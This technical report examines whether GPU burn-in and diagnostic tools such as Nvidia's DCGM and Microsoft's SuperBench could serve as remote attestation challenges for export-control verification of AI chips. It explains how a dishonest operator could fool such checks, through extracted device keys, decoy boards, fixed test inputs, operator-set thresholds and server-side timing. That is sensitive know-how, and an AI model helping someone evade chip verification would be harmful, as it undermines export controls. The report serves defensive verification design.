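# Using accelerator diagnostics and burn-in benchmarks as attestation challenges

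## What a performance challenge has to prove

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most of those in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Some arrive faulty and others wear out, so operators run demanding test programs on them before a new server starts real work (called burn-in) and at intervals afterwards. The programs multiply large matrices, fill and read the memory, and compare the speeds and results with those expected of a healthy chip. Anyone who watches a chip pass has good reason to think that the server contains a full, working accelerator. It is much less clear that the same programs could convince a remote party who cannot watch the test and does not trust the owner.

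Attestation gives a remote party, the verifier, evidence of what hardware or software it is dealing with. In a performance challenge, the verifier sends a task to the operator, who runs the accelerators and may have reason to deceive. If the operator returns the correct answer fast enough, the verifier concludes that suitable hardware did the work.

### The extracted-key problem

The demand for such a test comes mostly from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but chips can be moved after they are sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the controls assume someone can check who uses a chip after the sale and notice diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. Arms control is a longer-term reason for the demand. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) argues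 that states may not accept limits on their own AI development unless they can verify what their rivals' chips are doing.

The leading proposal for catching diverted chips is to measure delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a scheme in which a server in a known place exchanges a short message with the chip and times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 500 kilometres of fibre away. Using several servers narrows the area. IAPS estimates the precision at between 10 and 1,000 kilometres, which is coarse but often enough to tell one country from another. It estimates that setting up a scheme and running it for several years would cost under $1 million.

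The delay shows how far away the reply came from. Only a secret key stored on the chip shows which chip sent it, and *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) identifies this as the weak point. Nvidia did not design its key storage to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, and laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might be able to extract the key. The owner could then copy the key onto a cheap board at the approved address. The board would answer every ping on time with a valid signature while the accelerator worked somewhere else.

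Tee and Happel present this as a possibility, not something that has happened, and there is some reason to think it would be hard. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's H100 GPU, note that opening the chip package to probe it carries a high chance of permanent damage. A smuggler gains nothing by extracting a key if doing so destroys the chip, so the attack has to leave the accelerator working. That probably rules out most thieves, but it may not rule out a state.

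A performance challenge would help because a cheap board with a copied key can sign messages but cannot multiply matrices at an accelerator's speed. If the verifier followed the ping with a task that only a full accelerator could finish in time, the decoy would have to be an accelerator too. An operator would gain very little by moving one accelerator if another had to stay at the approved address.

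Tee and Happel propose a different remedy, a hardware fingerprint based on the small manufacturing differences between chips. Their program makes processing units across the GPU increment a shared counter at the same time, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. The manufacturer would record each chip's responses to many random seeds before sale, and the verifier would later send one of those seeds and compare the response with the record. On 24 rented H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs of each, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. The sample was small, and they had not yet established whether the fingerprints survive ageing, transport and changes of temperature.

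A performance challenge can't tell one H200 from another, as a fingerprint can. But it doesn't require a record made before the sale. The verifier only needs to know what that model of chip can do, so it could use the challenge on chips already in the field.

Timing is a problem for both. The fingerprinting program takes about 2.9 seconds, and a one per cent variation is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel to a site 2,900 kilometres away and back. This is why Tee and Happel ask for a very consistent running time, and the same problem affects any challenge that lasts seconds. A time limit can distinguish an accelerator from a slow board, but it will usually not reveal that the board passed the task to a real accelerator in another country. The challenge still makes a missing accelerator harder to hide, because it has to stay connected and interrupt its other work whenever the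 verifier issues a challenge.

### What Nvidia's signed report shows

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can already produce a signed attestation report. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into each chip and vouches for it with a chain of certificates that leads back to Nvidia. At start-up, the chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs the report. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's report holds 64 records, each with a hash (a short value computed from the data) of a component such as a piece of firmware, plus a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier checks the signature, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes. According to Nvidia, a pass proves that the hardware is genuine and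 runs authentic firmware. It does not establish how much working capacity the chip has, and none of the records measures speed. The evidence that Gu and colleagues gathered suggests that a small security processor generates the report, so the procedure need not use the main arithmetic units or the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with the chip. A GPU with badly degraded arithmetic units could presumably still return a valid report. The design also does not claim to protect against an attacker who physically extracts the key, since its threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

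A verifier who wants to know what a chip can do has to make it run a workload, because reading its internal counters is not enough. The H100 records its own arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use, but Ansari rates these counters the weakest of the metering options against a hostile operator, because they were designed for debugging and can be reached through firmware interfaces.

### Location checks in December 2026

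The relevant US bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad. The department would choose from options that include on-site audits and ping-based location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Lawmakers want to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. On December 3, Senate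 Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed including chip measures in that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The act was not yet law in early December.

Meanwhile, Nvidia announced on its own initiative on November 30, 2026 that it will require Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of GPUs, for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. According to Nvidia's installation guide, attestation is available only on the Blackwell generation and newer. On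 the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, the software runs without attestation.

### Six requirements

Tee and Happel's main requirements for a fingerprint are seeds that nobody can guess, steady timing, and a response that nobody can produce in time without live access to the chip. For a performance challenge, it helps to spell out more requirements.

1. Fresh, unpredictable input. Each task has to contain a nonce, a random value that the verifier uses only once and reveals only when the clock starts. Without it, the operator could work out the answers beforehand (precomputation), and a cheap board with a large disk would pass. The range of possible nonces must also be too large for anyone to work through in advance.

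2. An answer that depends on the whole computation. If the verifier asks for a matrix product but looks at one corner of it, the operator needs to compute only that corner. One remedy is to ask for a digest, a short hash of the entire result, which changes if any entry does. Another is to feed each step's result into the next, so that nobody can skip a step.

3. A cheap check. A verifier responsible for 100,000 GPUs cannot keep another 100,000 to repeat their work. General matrix multiplication (GEMM), the operation that dominates AI workloads, is unusually convenient here because of a shortcut known as Freivalds' algorithm. To test whether *C* = *AB* for matrices with *n* rows and columns, the verifier picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. The full product takes about 2*n*³ operations and the comparison about 6*n*². With *n* = 16,384 that is 8.8 trillion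 against 1.6 billion, a saving of more than 5,000 times. A wrong product slips past one such comparison at most half the time, and past twenty of them less than once in a million. There are two catches. The verifier needs *C* itself, about a gigabyte at this size, where a digest would be a few dozen bytes but would generally force the verifier to repeat the computation. And GPUs round their results, in ways that can vary with the order of operations, so the task must either use exact integer arithmetic or allow some tolerance. Digests allow none, since a single different bit changes the hash.

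4. Timing by the verifier's clock. The operator controls the clock on its own server, so the verifier has to time the exchange from sending the nonce to receiving the answer. The limit must sit above the slowest honest response, network delay included, and below the fastest response from lesser hardware. Suppose the accelerator needs 2 seconds and the best cheap substitute needs 12: a limit of 3 seconds works comfortably. If the substitute is an older accelerator that needs 2.5 seconds, a warm day or a busy network may be enough to blur the two.

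5. Load on both arithmetic and memory, at a level that lesser hardware cannot reach. A large GEMM reuses each number many times once the chip has loaded it, so it strains the arithmetic units far more than the memory. A board with quick arithmetic and a small, slow memory might do better than it should. The task therefore also has to occupy most of the HBM and read through it at full bandwidth. The H100s that Gu and colleagues examined have 80 gigabytes each, and a board with a quarter of that would have to fetch the rest over a slower link.

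6. Tolerable cost. A task that needs the full chip cannot share it with a training run. The operator may have to drain the node, which means moving all work off one server, usually with eight accelerators in it, before the test can begin. That can cost far more than the seconds of computation. If the total is too high the verifier will test seldom, and a test that passes on one day says little about the following months.

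A challenge that met all of these requirements would still show only that some full accelerator did the work. An operator who claimed ten GPUs and owned one could send all ten tasks to it. To prevent this, each chip must sign its answer and the nonce with its device key, and the verifier must challenge all the identities at a site at once, so that one accelerator cannot answer for several. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's report covers firmware and configuration but not the output of programs that run on the GPU, so somebody would have to build the link between the answer and the key. If an operator extracts the keys, anyone who has them can sign any answer, and the verifier can rely only on the work itself and how long it took.

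### Health tests and attestation

Data centre health tests assume an honest operator looking for faults. A company that runs the diagnostics in DCGM, Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager, wants to find its broken chips and would hurt only itself by faking a pass. The designers of such a test can reasonably publish the input and use the same one every time, so that results are comparable across chips. They can also let software on the tested server time the test and decide whether the chip reached the pass threshold, the speed or bandwidth that counts as healthy.

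If the operator may be dishonest, every one of those choices can be exploited. The operator can store the answer to a fixed input, recognise a published test and treat it specially, and alter the software that keeps the time. A remote verifier who receives the word "pass" learns only that the operator's server sent it. Academic work on timing-based software attestation does assume a hostile operator, but the industry's everyday tools did not come from that work.

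Fleet Intelligence uses both approaches. Nvidia describes a small agent on the host server that streams health data, gathered partly through DCGM, alongside cryptographic checks of the GPU's integrity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* notes that the customer installs the agent. This is a good arrangement for a customer worried about failing GPUs. A regulator worried about the customer can treat the signed report as evidence, but would largely have to take the customer's word for the health data.

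A chip that runs slow on a health test gets a repair ticket, but the same result under attestation brings its owner under suspicion. Slow chips are common enough for this to matter. If one honest GPU in a thousand missed the limit, each round of checks on a fleet of 100,000 would produce 100 false alarms. A verifier would have to respond to a failure with a retest, and to repeated failure with an inspection. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as international nuclear inspections do, rather than to make it impossible. That standard seems right for performance challenges as well. A challenge can be worth running even if a determined state could beat it, provided that beating it is expensive and tends to leave traces.

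## Nvidia's DCGM diagnostics

DCGM includes a suite of stress tests that an operator can start with a single command. The tests put roughly the load on a chip that a performance challenge would need, so the suite should be a strong candidate among existing programs for use as a challenge with little modification.

Nvidia intends the DCGM diagnostic suite to check that a server is ready before a job starts and to help administrators trace the fault after a job fails. It does not replace Nvidia's more thorough offline diagnostics.

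### The four run levels

Nvidia groups the tests into four levels. Each level repeats the tests of the one below and adds slower ones. The times in the table are upper limits for servers with eight Hopper GPUs and come from the suite's manual, Nvidia's *DCGM Diagnostics*. PCIe connects a GPU to its host server, and NVLink connects Nvidia GPUs directly to one another.

| Level | Time on eight Hopper GPUs | Tests added at this level |
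|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 2.5 seconds | software checks |
| 2 | under 10.5 minutes | memory patterns, memory bandwidth, PCIe and NVLink |
| 3 | under 35 minutes | GEMM-based diagnostic, targeted stress, targeted power, copying and communication between GPUs |
| 4 | under 2.25 hours | memtest, pulse test |

Level 1 checks for missing software libraries, wrong permissions, conflicting programs and memory faults that the GPU has already recorded. It is the only level that takes seconds, but it puts no real load on the chip, so it gives a verifier no evidence of what the chip can do.

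Actual run times vary by machine. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article says level 4 takes about an hour and a half. A sample report, *EXAMPLE GPU 001 MAAS validation*, shows level 3 finishing in 14 minutes 10 seconds on eight A100 cards, which are from the generation before Hopper. The GPUs can't do other work during either run. Nvidia's *Diagnostics*, a guide to preparing a run, warns that the longer suites can conflict with running processes and tells operators to drain the GPUs first.

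### The main tests

Three of the tests concern memory. The simplest, in level 2, allocates 75% of the GPU's memory by default, writes a pattern to it, and checks that it reads back correctly. It makes five passes, using all zeros, alternating ones and zeros, the inverse of that pattern, all ones, and zeros again. This is a good way to find stuck bits but poor evidence that the memory exists, because anyone who knows the pattern knows what every cell should contain. The 75% is also relative to the card's own memory, so a card with 24 gigabytes can pass by testing 18.

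The memory bandwidth test uses TRIAD, an operation from the STREAM benchmark. The GPU reads two arrays, multiplies one of them by a constant, adds the other and writes the sum to a third. Nvidia sets the total size of the arrays at 756 megabytes, about one per cent of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100, so the test provides almost no evidence of how much memory the GPU has. The program tries several access patterns, takes the best speed and compares it with a minimum.

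Memtest, in level 4, is the most thorough of the three. It offers eleven procedures, similar to those in the PC tool memtest86. One writes each location's address to that location, to detect faulty wiring. Another fills the memory, waits a minute and checks whether any bits have changed. By default, the program alternates between two others for ten minutes. The first fills a one-megabyte block with random numbers and uses them and their complements to test the rest of the memory. The second writes a random pattern to the whole memory, then checks and inverts it 1,000 times at the highest bandwidth the GPU can reach.

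The main arithmetic test is called "diagnostic". It multiplies matrices for three minutes, by default in each of 64-, 32- and 16-bit precision that the GPU supports, while also writing values across the memory and reading them back. The matrices start at 2,048 rows and columns on older chips and 8,192 on the Blackwell generation and newer, though Nvidia's sample configuration for the H100 also uses 8,192. The test fails if a computed value differs from the expected one. Since version 3.3.5, according to Nvidia's *DCGM Release Notes*, it has also failed if the result contains a NaN, the code for a calculation with no valid numerical answer.

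Targeted stress comes closest to a speed test. For 30 seconds, it keeps a queue of matrix multiplications waiting on the GPU and adjusts the load to hold a target speed, measured in GFLOPS (billions of floating-point operations per second). The GPU passes if it reaches 95% of the target. The test does not measure the GPU's maximum speed.

The other two tests concern power. The targeted power test runs matrix multiplications for two minutes, using matrix sizes that Nvidia found by experiment to draw a lot of power. The GPU passes if it reaches 75% of a target wattage, which is normally set one watt below the card's rated maximum. The pulse test switches the load rapidly on and off, in step across all the GPUs, to check whether the power supply can handle the surges. A verifier can learn little about computing capacity from either test, because a card can draw 350 watts without being an H100,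 and the power reading comes from the card's own sensors.

### Input and output

The first of the six requirements was fresh, unpredictable input from the verifier. DCGM's memory patterns are either published constants or random numbers that the server generates itself. For the GEMM-based test, Nvidia's *Diagnostic Plugin* reference for version 4.6 lists settings for duration, matrix size and precision, but none for a seed, the number from which a program generates pseudorandom data.

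Gpu-burn, a separate open-source tool, shows how such programs usually work. Its code, reproduced on a Tencent Cloud developer page, always seeds the random number generator with 10, so every run multiplies the same two matrices. Gpu-burn then repeats the multiplication many times and compares the results with one another. This check doesn't require the correct answer, because a healthy chip produces the same result each time.

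It matters little for attestation whether DCGM uses fixed matrices or draws new ones on each run, because in both cases they come from the operator's server and the verifier does not choose them. The operator can also read and alter the code that produces them, since Nvidia publishes DCGM's source under the Apache 2.0 licence.

An older version of the pulse test was closer to a challenge, because it could produce a checksum from a seed. The manual for DCGM 2.4, also titled *DCGM Diagnostics*, lists a random seed that the user can set (0xDEADCAFE by default), a single-precision matrix multiplication, and a choice of checking the results directly or by CRC, a short checksum. But the operator chose the seed, and a CRC protects only against accidental errors, since it is easy to construct false data with any chosen CRC. The current manual lists only two settings for the test, its duration and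 the patterns it uses.

The second and third requirements are that the answer should depend on the whole computation and that the verifier should be able to check it without much work. DCGM returns a verdict of pass, fail or skip for each test on each GPU, as text or JSON. Failures come with warnings and error codes, and some tests add measurements, such as the bandwidths and delays from the PCIe test. No test returns the matrix it computed or a digest of it, so a remote verifier has nothing to check. Users often reduce the verdict further. The test harness documented in Microsoft's *DCGMI* records each result as 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure or −1 for a skipped test.

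Even an honestly reported pass covers only the checks described for that test. Nvidia's *Diagnostic Plugins* warns that a pass "is not a general statement that the GPU is healthy". Dell says the suite can miss errors that appear only under particular workloads or after long runs.

The fourth requirement was that the verifier time the test with its own clock. DCGM calculates every speed by dividing work done by time elapsed, and the tested server supplies both numbers. Timing the whole run from outside would not help, because most of the tests run for a fixed period whether the chip is fast or slow.

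### Pass thresholds

The fifth requirement was a load that lesser hardware cannot handle. DCGM loads both arithmetic and memory heavily, so whether it meets this requirement depends on how high its pass thresholds are and who sets them.

The operator can set the thresholds for passing a test. According to Nvidia's *Diagnostic Configuration File*, each test has built-in values, which a file supplied by Nvidia overrides for each model of GPU. The operator's own file overrides Nvidia's, and anything the operator types on the command line overrides everything else. The operator can also tell the program to ignore particular error codes. These options have ordinary uses. A company may have good reason to cap the power of its cards, for example, and a test that required full power would then fail every one of them. But a remote verifier who reads "pass" would also need to know the thresholds, and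 would have to trust the operator to report them.

A card can pass while running well below its peak even if the operator keeps Nvidia's values. For the PCIe version of the H100, the sample configuration sets a target of 15,375 GFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic for the targeted stress test and a memory bandwidth threshold of 1,230,000 megabytes (1.23 terabytes) per second. The card's datasheet peaks are about 51,000 GFLOPS in that precision and 2 terabytes per second. The bandwidth threshold is therefore about 60% of the peak. The arithmetic target is 30%, and since the test accepts 95% of the target, a card running at 29% of its peak would pass.

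Cheaper cards can exceed these thresholds. The A100, which came out two years before the H100, peaks at 19,500 GFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic. Its 80-gigabyte SXM version (which plugs directly into a server's board) has a memory bandwidth of 2,039 gigabytes per second, according to the specifications in *gpu network constants*. Both figures are well above the thresholds. The RTX 5090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000, is also well above them, with roughly 105,000 GFLOPS and 1.8 terabytes per second, though it has only 32 gigabytes of memory.

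The gaming card does so well because the test measures plain 32-bit arithmetic, where the H100's lead shrinks or disappears. Most of an AI accelerator's speed comes from its tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single step, usually at 16 bits or fewer, and the H100 is far ahead in this kind of arithmetic. The H20, which Nvidia cut down to comply with US export rules for China, has about 15% of the tensor performance of a full H100 and would still clear both thresholds comfortably. The test therefore misses the difference in tensor performance that matters to a verifier enforcing export rules.

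DCGM would not normally apply the H100's thresholds to any of these cards. It selects thresholds by the PCI device ID, a code that identifies the card's model to the server, and Nvidia generally supports only level 1 on gaming cards. This prevents mix-ups on an honest machine, but a verifier who trusted the device ID would have little need for the test.

These thresholds are reasonable for finding faults. The diagnostic has to pass every healthy card, including one in a warm part of the room, and a card with a serious fault tends to miss the threshold by a wide margin or return wrong answers. If no configuration sets a value, the minimum for memory bandwidth defaults to 100 megabytes per second, a speed an ordinary hard disk can reach.

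The "diagnostic" test can also compare the GPUs in a server with one another, flagging any whose speed, clock rate or power falls below the group's average by more than a fraction the operator chooses. These comparisons are off by default. Nvidia describes the limit as "a comparative threshold, not an absolute performance guarantee". Suppose the tolerance is 20%, seven GPUs run at full speed and the eighth runs at 70%. The average is 96%, so the limit is 77% and the slow GPU fails. If all eight run at 70%, the average is also 70% and they all pass. The comparison therefore can't detect that every GPU in a server has been replaced with the same substitute model.

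AMD's equivalent uses the same approach. Its stress module, described in AMD's *User guide*, runs matrix multiplications and checks whether the GPU reaches a target speed set in a configuration file.

The sixth requirement is tolerable cost. The diagnostic levels that give the GPUs any work require a drained server for between ten minutes and two hours, and a later section prices this downtime for a training cluster. *GPU Under Pressure* (2025) also cautions that regular testing with gpu-burn can significantly shorten a GPU's life. False alarms would matter too. By Nvidia's account, the pulse test could report a problem with a healthy GPU until version 3.3.6, and an earlier bug caused every GPU in a server to be reported as faulty when only one had failed.

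### Turning a GEMM test into a challenge

The matrix multiplication inside these tests is still a good basis for a challenge, and we can work out what converting the tests would involve.

The verifier starts its clock and sends a nonce of, say, 32 bytes. The chip expands the nonce into two matrices, *A* and *B*, with a pseudorandom generator that both sides have agreed on, and multiplies them. If each matrix has *n* = 32,768 rows and columns, the multiplication requires 2*n*³, or about 7.0 × 10¹³, operations. At 600 TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second), it takes about 0.12 seconds. The assumed speed is realistic for 16-bit arithmetic on the SXM version of the H100, for which SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists a peak of 989 TFLOPS.

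A tenth of a second is too short, because ordinary network delays could hide the difference between a good chip and a poor one. Chaining the products, so that each result goes into the next multiplication, makes the test longer. Twenty products take an H100 about 2.3 seconds. An A100, with a peak of 312 TFLOPS, would need at least 4.5 seconds, so a 3-second limit would separate the two even over a slow connection. That limit would not separate an H100 from an H200. SemiAnalysis lists the same arithmetic peak for both, and the H200's only advantage is its larger, faster memory.

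Checking the answer is harder because the operator must send the result *C*. For one product of this size, *C* has more than a billion entries, which take up 2.1 gigabytes at two bytes each or 4.3 at four. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the larger version takes 3.4 seconds to send, nearly thirty times as long as the multiplication took. One round of checks on 100,000 GPUs would send the verifier between 200 and 430 terabytes. Once the verifier has *C*, checking a single product with Freivalds' algorithm takes about *n*/3, or 11,000, times fewer operations than the multiplication itself. If the chip rounds the numbers at each step of a chain, the verifier can't easily skip the intermediate steps and would want all twenty results.

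A tolerance wide enough to allow for legitimate rounding differences may also accept an answer that the operator computed faster by using lower precision.

Alternatively, the operator could return only a digest, and the verifier could repeat the computation on its own GPU. This takes little computation because the challenges are short. Repeating a 2.3-second chain for each of 100,000 chips takes about 65 hours on one GPU, so three GPUs could check the whole fleet once a day. The verifier could also do the work in advance, as long as it kept the nonces secret. The main difficulty is that the two digests match only if both sides use identical arithmetic, down to the order of the additions. In practice, this requires the same GPU model and the same version of Nvidia's software libraries. The verifier would have to keep a matching machine for every combination that operators use, and update each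 one whenever an operator did.

#### Exact arithmetic

Using whole numbers avoids the rounding. Every matrix entry can be a whole number between −125 and 125, which fits in eight bits. Each entry of a product is then the sum of 32,768 terms of magnitude at most 125² = 15,625, so its magnitude is at most 512 million and it fits in a 32-bit integer. Before the next product, the chip replaces each sum with its remainder on division by the prime 251, shifted into the range −125 to 125. Every correct program then gets the same answer whatever order it adds in, so digests from different GPU models will match.

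Remainders also let the verifier check a whole chain from its last matrix alone. Suppose the task is to compute

*C* = *A* *B*₁ *B*₂ … *B*₂₀ (modulo 251),

where the nonce determines all twenty-one matrices on the right. The verifier picks a random vector *r* and multiplies it by *B*₂₀, then multiplies the result by *B*₁₉, and so on back to *A*. It compares the final vector with *Cr*. This takes 22 multiplications of a matrix by a vector, about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ operations, against 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for the chain: a saving of about 30,000 times. If the entries of *r* range over all 251 remainders, a wrong answer survives one such comparison at most once in 251 times, and three comparisons less than once in 15 million. The matrices in the chain have to be different, because there are quick ways to compute a high power of a single matrix.

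The result still takes up a gigabyte, but the verifier doesn't need all of it. The chip can hash each row of *C* separately, then hash the hashes in pairs, and repeat until a single 32-byte hash remains (a Merkle tree). The verifier stops the clock when it receives this hash, and only then names, say, 44 rows at random. The operator sends those rows, with the few intermediate hashes that prove they belong to the original answer. The verifier checks each row by multiplying the matching row of *A* through the twenty matrices.

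If the operator had computed only 90% of the rows, the chance that all 44 would fall within that part is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. The method would usually miss a single wrong entry. That would be a serious flaw in a health test, but a verifier checking capacity can accept it, since an operator who did 99% of the work needed 99% of an accelerator. The operator sends about 1.5 megabytes for each chip, and the verifier still does less than 1/700 of the work the chain requires.

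Exact arithmetic also has drawbacks. It exercises the integer side of the tensor cores, while AI training relies mostly on floating-point numbers, so it would work poorly on a chip with little integer capacity. An H100 also handles eight-bit integers up to twice as fast as 16-bit floating-point numbers, so the chain would need about forty products to last as long. And when setting the time limit, the verifier must assume that the operator uses the fastest method available. Strassen's algorithm, for instance, replaces eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven. People often avoid it in floating-point work because it makes rounding errors worse, but exact arithmetic has no rounding errors.

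#### The missing memory test

The chain hardly tests memory. Two matrices and their product occupy a few of the H100's 80 gigabytes. In the 16-bit version, reading the inputs once and writing the result at four bytes per entry moves 8.6 gigabytes. An H100 can do this in less than 3 milliseconds at its full bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, while the arithmetic takes about 120 milliseconds. Real programs read some of the data several times, but a card with a fraction of the H100's bandwidth could still move the data fast enough.

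The challenge therefore needs a second part that fills the HBM and reads through it at full speed. Memtest would be the natural starting point, with the nonce supplying its random pattern, but the data would have to take longer to recompute than to read. Otherwise, the chip could regenerate any part of the pattern from the nonce instead of storing it. The results along the chain don't meet this requirement. A whole result takes a good fraction of a second to produce, but the operator can recompute a single row with little compute, using the same shortcut that lets the verifier check one.

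### What remains of DCGM

After this conversion, very little of the original program is left. The verifier replaces the input, the clock and the pass threshold. The test returns a digest and a sample of rows instead of a verdict, and the chip's device key would have to sign the digest, which DCGM does not do. The large matrix multiplication remains, but it is a call to Nvidia's standard mathematical library, which any programmer can use. The number format might also change, although the optional tests in Nvidia's Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD) already include integer matrix multiplication.

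The less obvious parts of DCGM's diagnostics are the ones worth keeping for attestation. Nvidia has worked out which matrix sizes keep each GPU model fully busy, and how to queue the work so that the chip never waits. It also maintains a file of expected values for dozens of models, and a verifier could use this file as the template for a stricter one. *DCGM Multi-Node Diagnostics* describes a test in Nvidia's newer multi-node suite, Mnubergemm, that coordinates matrix multiplications across many servers. A verifier who challenges every GPU at a site at once would need similar coordination, but started from outside the site.

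DCGM in its present form could also help after a chip fails a challenge. A chip that misses the time limit may be a substitute, or it may be overheating or have faulty memory, and DCGM is good at finding such hardware faults. If an inspector visited the site and ran level 3 from their own copy of the software, most of the objections about altered programs and lenient configuration files would no longer apply. The thresholds would still be low, so the inspector would have to rely on the measured speeds and disregard a pass result.

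## Fleet burn-in and node validation: Microsoft's SuperBench and its successors

Cloud operators with thousands of GPUs automatically test each node when the hardware arrives, after a repair, and often before a new job starts on it, partly because one failed node can stop a whole training job. Crusoe, a company that rents out GPU clusters, cites production figures of one failure about every 47 days in a group of 8 GPUs, every 8 hours among 1,024, and every 1.8 hours among 16,384. These tests already take nodes out of service and put them under heavy load, so a verifier might be able to add a challenge with little extra overhead.

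### What operators run, and when

Acceptance tests on delivery take the longest. AMD tells customers accepting a new cluster to run five network tests for two hours each, then train large language models for 24 hours on two or three sets of up to 128 nodes. Before the customer gets a cluster, Crusoe runs automated tests on single nodes and groups of nodes, then real multi-node training jobs.

Routine checks are shorter. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Erlangen National High Performance Computing Center in Germany tests its entire clusters every two weeks and runs each benchmark for at least ten minutes. Checks after repairs and between jobs have to be quicker still, because the operator earns nothing from a node while it is out of service. Operators therefore have to decide which tests to run and how often, and Microsoft built SuperBench to make that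 decision automatically.

### How SuperBench chooses its tests

Microsoft checks nodes in its Azure cloud with SuperBench. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a slowdown that ordinary monitoring tends to miss. AI servers contain spare parts, such as extra memory rows and network links, which take over when something breaks. The node keeps running but slows down as the spares run out. Among Azure nodes whose GPUs had replaced memory rows after one to ten correctable errors, 5.6% ran real workloads more slowly than they should. Among those with more than ten errors, 83.3% did.

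To choose benchmarks, Xiong and colleagues examined more than 56,000 GPU jobs and picked a few common model types, including BERT, GPT-2 and ResNet, with the settings that customers used most. They added small tests for single components, including GEMM and gpu-burn, and others for common combinations of work. Some A100 nodes slowed down only when they computed and communicated at the same time, and passed every test that did only one of these. A matrix multiplication challenge would also have missed that fault, though this hardly matters to a verifier who only wants to know whether an A100 is present.

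#### Learning the pass threshold from the fleet

A datasheet gives a chip's peak speed but not the speed at which a healthy node should train BERT. SuperBench works this out from the fleet. For each benchmark, it records a series of speeds from every node and compares nodes by their cumulative distributions, *F*(*x*), the share of a node's measurements at or below speed *x*. The distance between two nodes is

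*d* = ∫ |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)| / max(*F*₁(*x*), *F*₂(*x*)) d*x*,

scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and their similarity is 1 − *d*. An average could hide a GPU that is usually fast but stalls now and then, whereas the whole distribution shows the stalls.

The program uses the node most similar to all the others as its reference. It excludes every node whose similarity to the reference is 0.95 or less, picks a new reference from the rest, and repeats until no more nodes are excluded. When it tests a node later, it counts differences only where the node is slower than the reference. If every node ran at a steady speed, the rule would fail any node about 5% slower than the reference.

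#### Deciding when to test

The full set of benchmarks takes too long to run before every job, so a component called the Selector estimates how likely each node is to fail during the coming job. It uses the node's running time, its past incidents and the time since the last one. Past incidents help predict failure because the average time between incidents fell from 719 hours for a node's first to 152 hours for its twentieth.

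The Selector then combines the estimates. If node *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of an incident, the job has probability *p* = 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ). With 100 nodes at 1% each, *p* is about 63%. When *p* exceeds a set limit, the Selector adds benchmarks one at a time, taking the one that reduces the risk most per minute of testing. If the chosen benchmarks would have caught a share *C* of past defects, the remaining risk is *p*(1 − *C*), and the Selector stops once this falls below the limit. A defect found by more than one benchmark counts once, so if one benchmark found two of ten known defects and another found three, with one in common, *C* is 0.4.

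The failure model, a neural network version of a standard method in survival analysis, scored 93.1% for accuracy, against 75.1% for a model with a constant failure rate. The score is based on the error in predicting the time of the next incident, relative to a span of 2,400 hours, so 93.1% seems to mean an average error of about 165 hours, or nearly a week. That is accurate enough to decide which nodes need attention, but not to predict when a particular node will fail.

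New nodes, software upgrades, job allocations and customer complaints can all trigger a check. The Selector also looks for high-risk nodes at regular intervals.

### The simulation and the real fleet

Azure had used SuperBench from the day it introduced each new type of GPU server, so it had no unvalidated fleet for comparison. Xiong and colleagues instead simulated 30 days of operation, based on four months of incident records from internal clusters with about 1,000 nodes that had never run validation. They compared running no validation, running the full benchmark set at every job allocation and incident, and running only the benchmarks the Selector chose.

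| Policy | Validation time per node | Mean time between incidents |
|---|---|---|
| No validation | 0 hours | 11.59 hours |
| Full set | 100.40 hours | 236.26 hours |
| Selector | 7.96 hours | 262.05 hours |

The Selector made the time between incidents 22.61 times as long as with no validation, and used 92.07% less validation time than the full set. It let through slightly more incidents than the full set, but its nodes spent more time working, which raises the time between incidents because that measure is working time divided by the number of incidents.

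The 22-fold improvement is probably optimistic. The simulation assumed that the full set finds every defect, which no real test suite does. It also assumed that a repair takes a day and a half without validation and one hour with it, because validated fleets keep healthy spares ready to swap in. This difference in repair time must account for much of the simulated rise in node utilization, from about 19% to 90.7%. The saving in validation time depends less on either assumption.

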